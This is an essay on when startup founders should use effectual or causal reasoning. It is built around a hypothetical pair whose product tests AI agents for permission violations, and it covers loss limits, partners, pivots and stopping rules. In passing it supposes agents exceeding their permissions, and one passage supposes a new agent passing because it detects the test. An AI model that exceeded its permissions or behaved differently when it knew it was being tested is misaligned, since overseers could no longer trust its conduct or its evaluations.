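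How much analysis they need depends on how much they would lose by choosing wrong. A prototype takes two weeks and costs them $5,000, so a month of analysis would cost as much as building two. If the most promising test would take seven months to build, a month of analysis would be well worth it. Either way, they can't skip the theory of change, because a prototype won't show whether catching these violations would prevent serious harm.

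Ruth and Daniel can make one useful forecast from METR's measurements. Over their nine months, the length of task that AI can complete will grow about sixfold at the recent rate, or about 2.4-fold at the older one. They should make their tasks adjustable in either case, so they don't need to know which rate is right.

Checking the prototype calls for causal logic. The founders plant 40 violations in records of agents' work and, before running the test, decide to drop it if it catches fewer than 32. A test that catches 90 percent of violations on average would fail this check only about 2 percent of the time, and one that catches 60 percent would pass less than 1 percent of the time.

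### How much to risk

Using effectual logic, Ruth and Daniel would ask how much they could bear to lose. They settle on $60,000, which leaves $30,000 to live on while they look for jobs.

Using causal logic, they would ask what more spending could achieve. Suppose they are applying for a $400,000 grant, and spending $30,000 on computing power would improve their chances. If the spending raised their chances by 15 percentage points, it would be worth $60,000 on average, twice its cost, but if it raised them by only 5 points, it would be worth $20,000. They have never applied for a grant and can't tell which figure is closer, so the limit is the better guide. The calculation would become more useful if the funder told them how applicants with larger demonstrations had fared.

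Founders still have to plan around what they do know. If the funder takes three months to decide, they must apply by the end of the third month to get an answer before their $60,000 runs out. They also need a test for possible harm to other people, which the limit on their own losses doesn't cover.

### Whom to accept as a partner

After three months they have spent $30,000. Priya's company offers them $5,000 a month and access to records of its agents' work. A researcher at a leading AI developer calls the test exciting but makes no commitment.

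A purely effectual pair would work with the company. *The Pivot Rules Most Founders Ignore*, from the Darden School of Business, advises founders to ask "Would you pay for this now?" instead of "Would you use this?" A purely causal pair might decide that the most dangerous agents will come from leading developers. They would then turn down the company and keep pursuing the researcher.

The company's money would halve their monthly losses, so the remaining $30,000 of their limit would last six months instead of three. But they need to know whether the company's agents break rules in ways that might also matter in more powerful models. They could settle that better by checking a sample of the records than by making a forecast.

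The terms of the deal determine how far ahead the founders have to look. If they can cancel the contract every month, they only need to believe that the next month's work will be useful. If the company wanted exclusive rights for two years, the founders would need a view about which agents will matter in two years.

Ruth and Daniel may not agree. Galkina and colleagues note that founders of the same venture can use different logics and reach conflicting decisions. One of SunCo's two founders experimented with existing technology while the other pursued a separate, large planned project. Ruth and Daniel would do better to agree, before anyone makes an offer, on which terms they would refuse.

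### A new model makes the test obsolete

They accept the company's offer. Three months later the funder turns them down, and in the same week the company switches to a new agent that completes all 200 of their test tasks without a violation.

A purely effectual pair would look at what they still have, including a collection of older agents' violations and a partner who trusts them, and ask who would commit to a new use for it. A purely causal pair would treat the new agent as an obstacle to their plan and either try to carry on as intended, perhaps by making the tasks harder, or work out which of their assumptions had failed.

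Ruth and Daniel first need to know why the agent passed. It might stay within its permissions, the tasks might be too easy, or it might detect the test. They could check 200 of its real tasks at the company for violations. If they find eight, the agent still violates its permissions and the test no longer detects it. If they find none, the true rate is probably below 1.5 percent, though even a rare violation could be serious.

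They can't learn from this experiment what to build next. Sarasvathy and Aman Bhuwania, whose research the Darden article describes, have a strict rule that a founder should change direction only when somebody's commitment brings the new direction within the founder's affordable loss. Suppose the two founders find eight violations, and the company offers $10,000 a month for a tool that monitors real tasks. The offer satisfies the rule, but they should also ask whether the tool still serves their purpose.

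The rule would stop them from changing course after every comment. But it fits badly with one of the article's examples, Nvidia's move into AI hardware, which the article presents as a way of escaping conflicting signals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called this a "zero-billion-dollar market," so there were no customers to commit anything. A founder could therefore cite the article to justify either waiting for a commitment or going ahead without one.

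She may also change direction without noticing. *Rethinking the Pivot*, another Darden article, describes three firms that changed course gradually, through a series of decisions. Ruth and Daniel could guard against unnoticed changes by comparing their current work with their original purpose every few months.

### When to stop

Before they started, Ruth and Daniel wrote down four rules.

| When they check | Rule | What it prevents |
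|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | Drop the test if it catches fewer than 32 of 40 planted violations | Working on a tool that doesn't function |
| Month 4 | Close if nobody has committed money, staff or data | Working without partners |
| Every month | Stop spending savings at $60,000 | Losing more than they can afford |
| Month 12 | Close if no user has changed how it uses an agent because of their findings | Working without reducing any risk |

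They accepted the monitoring contract, so by month 12 they have spent $45,000 and the company is covering their costs. A purely effectual pair would have no reason to stop, because they are within their limit and still have a committed partner. A purely causal pair would compare what they expect to achieve in another year with what they could do elsewhere. That comparison is hard to make without a specific alternative, but a job offer from a team with a good record would make it easier.

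The loss limit caps how much of their own money they spend, and the other rules determine whether the work should continue. If the test had failed in month 2, they would have dropped the work with $40,000 of their limit unspent. If they had reached the $60,000 limit with excellent results, they could have continued with someone else's money.

Stopping rules can also lead founders to close a good project. Suppose the tool is useful, and each user has an independent 20 percent chance of changing something because of it within the year. With five users, the chance that none of them changes anything is 33 percent. With ten, it is 11 percent. Ruth and Daniel should therefore find more users before relying on the rule for month 12.

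Few new organizations can collect as much evidence as a scientist would want. *Pivot, persist or perish* (Hunt, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) refers to the "extraordinarily tight boundary conditions" for treating entrepreneurs as scientists.

It also matters that Ruth and Daniel wrote the rules before they had much money. Read and Sarasvathy propose that novices with more resources act more causally and are more likely to stick to their original vision despite bad feedback. If that is right, founders will find it harder to set strict rules after they receive a large grant.

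### The case against mixing

A founder who decides after the fact whether to reason causally or effectually can justify almost anything. Suppose that no user has changed anything by month 12. If Ruth and Daniel want to continue, they can say they are effectual founders who can still afford to lose $15,000. If they had already lost all they could afford but had promising results, they could have called themselves causal founders and borrowed money because the expected value was high. They could accept a lucrative contract because it is a commitment, and refuse an awkward one because it doesn't fit their theory of change. Each choice would follow a respectable principle, so nobody could show that they had broken their own rules.

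A founder who keeps to one logic has less freedom. A strictly effectual founder can't exceed her limit, however good her prospects look, and a strictly causal one can't ignore a failed test just because she can afford to continue. These restrictions will sometimes lead to bad decisions, but they protect a founder from her wish to keep going.

Research on combining the logics doesn't answer this objection. In Smolka and colleagues' survey, founders who used both tended to report the best results, but they rated their own results. Reymen and colleagues call the ability to shift between logics a key entrepreneurial capability, but the founders they studied often shifted when money ran short or investors pressed them. Founders who were picking whichever argument suited them would have shifted then too.

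Written rules are a partial answer. Before each major decision, Ruth and Daniel could record which forecast they are relying on, if any, and what would change their minds. They could give a copy to someone outside the organization and agree to change a rule only with that person's consent and before they know how the decision turned out.

This won't help with decisions that nobody foresaw, which effectuation is supposed to handle best. Founders could adopt a few general rules for those decisions, such as never raising their loss limit within a month of bad news.

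A founder who keeps to one logic can still find a way to justify continuing. An effectual founder can raise the limit she set on her losses, and a causal founder can adjust her estimates until continuing looks worthwhile. A founder who mixes the two can do both, so she has more need of rules that someone else can check.
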